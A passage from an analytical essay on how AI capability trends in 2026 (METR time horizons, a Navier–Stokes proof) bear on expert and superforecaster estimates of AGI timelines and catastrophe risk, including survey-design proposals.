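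METR's 80% figure for May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Projecting roughly from there, it would reach eight hours around October 2026 if it also doubled every 3.6 months, or around February 2027 if it doubled only every seven months. Either date is about three years earlier than the median expert expected.

Single measurements of this kind are imprecise because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

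The trend in task lengths is more reliable than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the task lengths. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

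Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple also doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The gains of 2026 were at time horizons well above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain them.

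### How far the panel moved

LEAP measures AI's expected impact using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panel members gave probabilities for the level AI will have reached by 2040.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

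Most people (about 74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast. Another 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% (about 29 people) lowered it by more than one level. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen nearly a quarter of the time.

Superforecasters started with lower estimates than the experts and moved further, which halved the gap between them. This may be because people with more doubts about current methods had more to revise. But the published results don't show whether anyone's view of those methods changed, and superforecasters may revise their forecasts more readily than experts do.

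Forecasters can also expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting more danger, because curing most diseases and causing a war would both count as large impacts. Superforecasters raised their impact forecast the most, but they were also more optimistic than experts. In the same spring survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

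The second survey closed on May 11, four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, so the small rise does not measure how the panel reacted to the most striking results of 2026.

### The missing second catastrophe estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute collected catastrophe estimates from LEAP in May and June 2026, but no comparable estimates from 2025 are known. Researchers have asked other groups about catastrophe more than once, but usually to see whether discussion changes minds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel that rated AI risks in three rounds in late 2025, with members reading each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months. The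 specialists were more pessimistic about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

These exercises give people new arguments while AI stays much the same. To test how losing the doubt affects estimates of catastrophe, researchers need to follow people long enough for AI to improve.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered 38 shorter-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. If people worried about catastrophe were also surprised by that progress, their estimates may have risen along with those of the doubters. A survey would have to compare how much the two groups' estimates changed, not just check whether the doubters' estimates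 rose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that tracks the probability of catastrophe over time. The forecasts come from LLMs, so they don't show whether people changed their minds, and they could shift just because a newer model replaced an older one.

High estimates from individuals also don't show whether estimates moved as AI systems improved. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a figure of about 50% for human extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but a single figure doesn't show whether he used to give a lower one. Where an earlier estimate exists, the change may have another cause, as when Marcus raised his estimate because of Musk's conduct.

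Timelines may have moved the most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a METR assessment of research at Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, though he doesn't say how many. METR had concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which gives skeptics some reason to be cautious about the conclusion.

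LEAP could repeat its catastrophe question in 2027 and add one about whether current methods can reach general intelligence. Suppose 264 people answered both times, a quarter of them lost their doubt about current methods, and changes in individuals' log odds of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 1.5. The survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if losing the doubt multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 1.8. In the Bayes' rule example above, the doubter's odds were multiplied by about 2.5 for a catastrophe by 2035, but by only 1.23 for one by 2100. A survey of this size might find the effect if it asked about 2035, but would probably miss it if it asked only about 2100.

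### Success where answers can be checked

Doubters can reply that AI has improved most in fields where a computer can check the answer. In trial-and-error training, developers can automatically reward a correct proof or a working program, but they can't easily reward a good choice of research topic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this reply. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speedup.

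METR's November tests included work that requires judgment. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

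Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google saw. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, since employees don't give AI a standard set, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

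The reply is more convincing about AI's current abilities than about its future ones. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. That is far behind their record in mathematics, but progress has not stalled so far, as it would have to if skeptics are right that open-ended work will stay out of AI's reach.

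Spending on AI also gives skeptics little support. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently find the systems useful, although much of the revenue could come from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check.

A doubter who always regarded mathematics as a special case has less reason to revise their estimates. In the Bayes' rule example, suppose they had given the breakthrough a 20% chance, instead of 5%, if current methods are not enough for AGI. Their confidence in current methods would rise only from 20% to 27%, and their estimate of a catastrophe by 2035 from 1.8% to 2.3%. This defense is fair for people who made the exception beforehand, but the LEAP forecasters who said LLMs could not solve a Millennium Prize problem had not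 made it.

### What counts as the same method

Doubters can also reply that the systems of 2026 differ in more than scale from the ones they doubted. Developers have added trial-and-error training and tools, and now organize models into large teams. On this view, the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show what scaling alone can do, because the LLMs had a great deal of help.

The LEAP forecasts show how hard this is to judge. Forecasters with high estimates expected LLMs to succeed with modest improvements and specialized tools, including Lean, a program that checks proofs by explicit rules. Some with low estimates thought a neurosymbolic system would be necessary. A team of LLMs that produces computer-checked proofs fits the first group's prediction, but someone could also call it neurosymbolic.

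The AAAI poll has the same problem. Its question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which may or may not include today's systems, depending on how broadly one reads the phrase.

| What "scaling up current AI approaches" covers | Do the leading systems of 2026 qualify? | Would AGI built from them count against the doubters? |
|---|---|---|
| Only more text, parameters and computing power in the initial training | No | No |
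| Also the trial-and-error training and tools already in use by early 2025 | Mostly | Probably |
| Any neural network trained on large amounts of data | Yes | Yes |

The middle reading seems the most natural. When AAAI published the poll in March 2025, developers were already training models on human feedback, teaching them to reason at length and connecting them to tools, so the current approaches included all three. Doubters have a better case if they meant LLMs trained only to predict text, although AAAI's wording was broader.

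It is harder to say whether large teams of agents count as scaling. Running 10,000 copies of a model takes more computing power, as scaling does, but getting them to divide up a problem and combine their results also takes new engineering.

Doubters who count trial-and-error training, tools and teamwork as a new method can still doubt scaling. But if these were the missing ideas, researchers found them and made them work within a few years. That makes it harder to defend the expectation of a long delay, and any low catastrophe estimate that relied on that delay.

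The ambiguity would also distort the results of a repeated survey. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI and expected AGI in 2060. By 2027 the researcher expects AGI in 2040, from teams of LLM agents, but considers these a new method and so still answers "unlikely". Their catastrophe estimate may have doubled while their survey answer stayed the same. Another researcher might switch from "unlikely" to "likely" only because they now count agents as scaling, even though their forecast hasn't changed. Both cases would make the link between doubt and catastrophe estimates look weaker than it is.

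A survey could avoid this by describing a system instead of naming a method. It could ask how likely AGI is to come from a neural network that developers train first on text and then by trial and error, connect to tools, and run in many copies. Respondents could then give the same answer whether they call this approach scaling or a new method.
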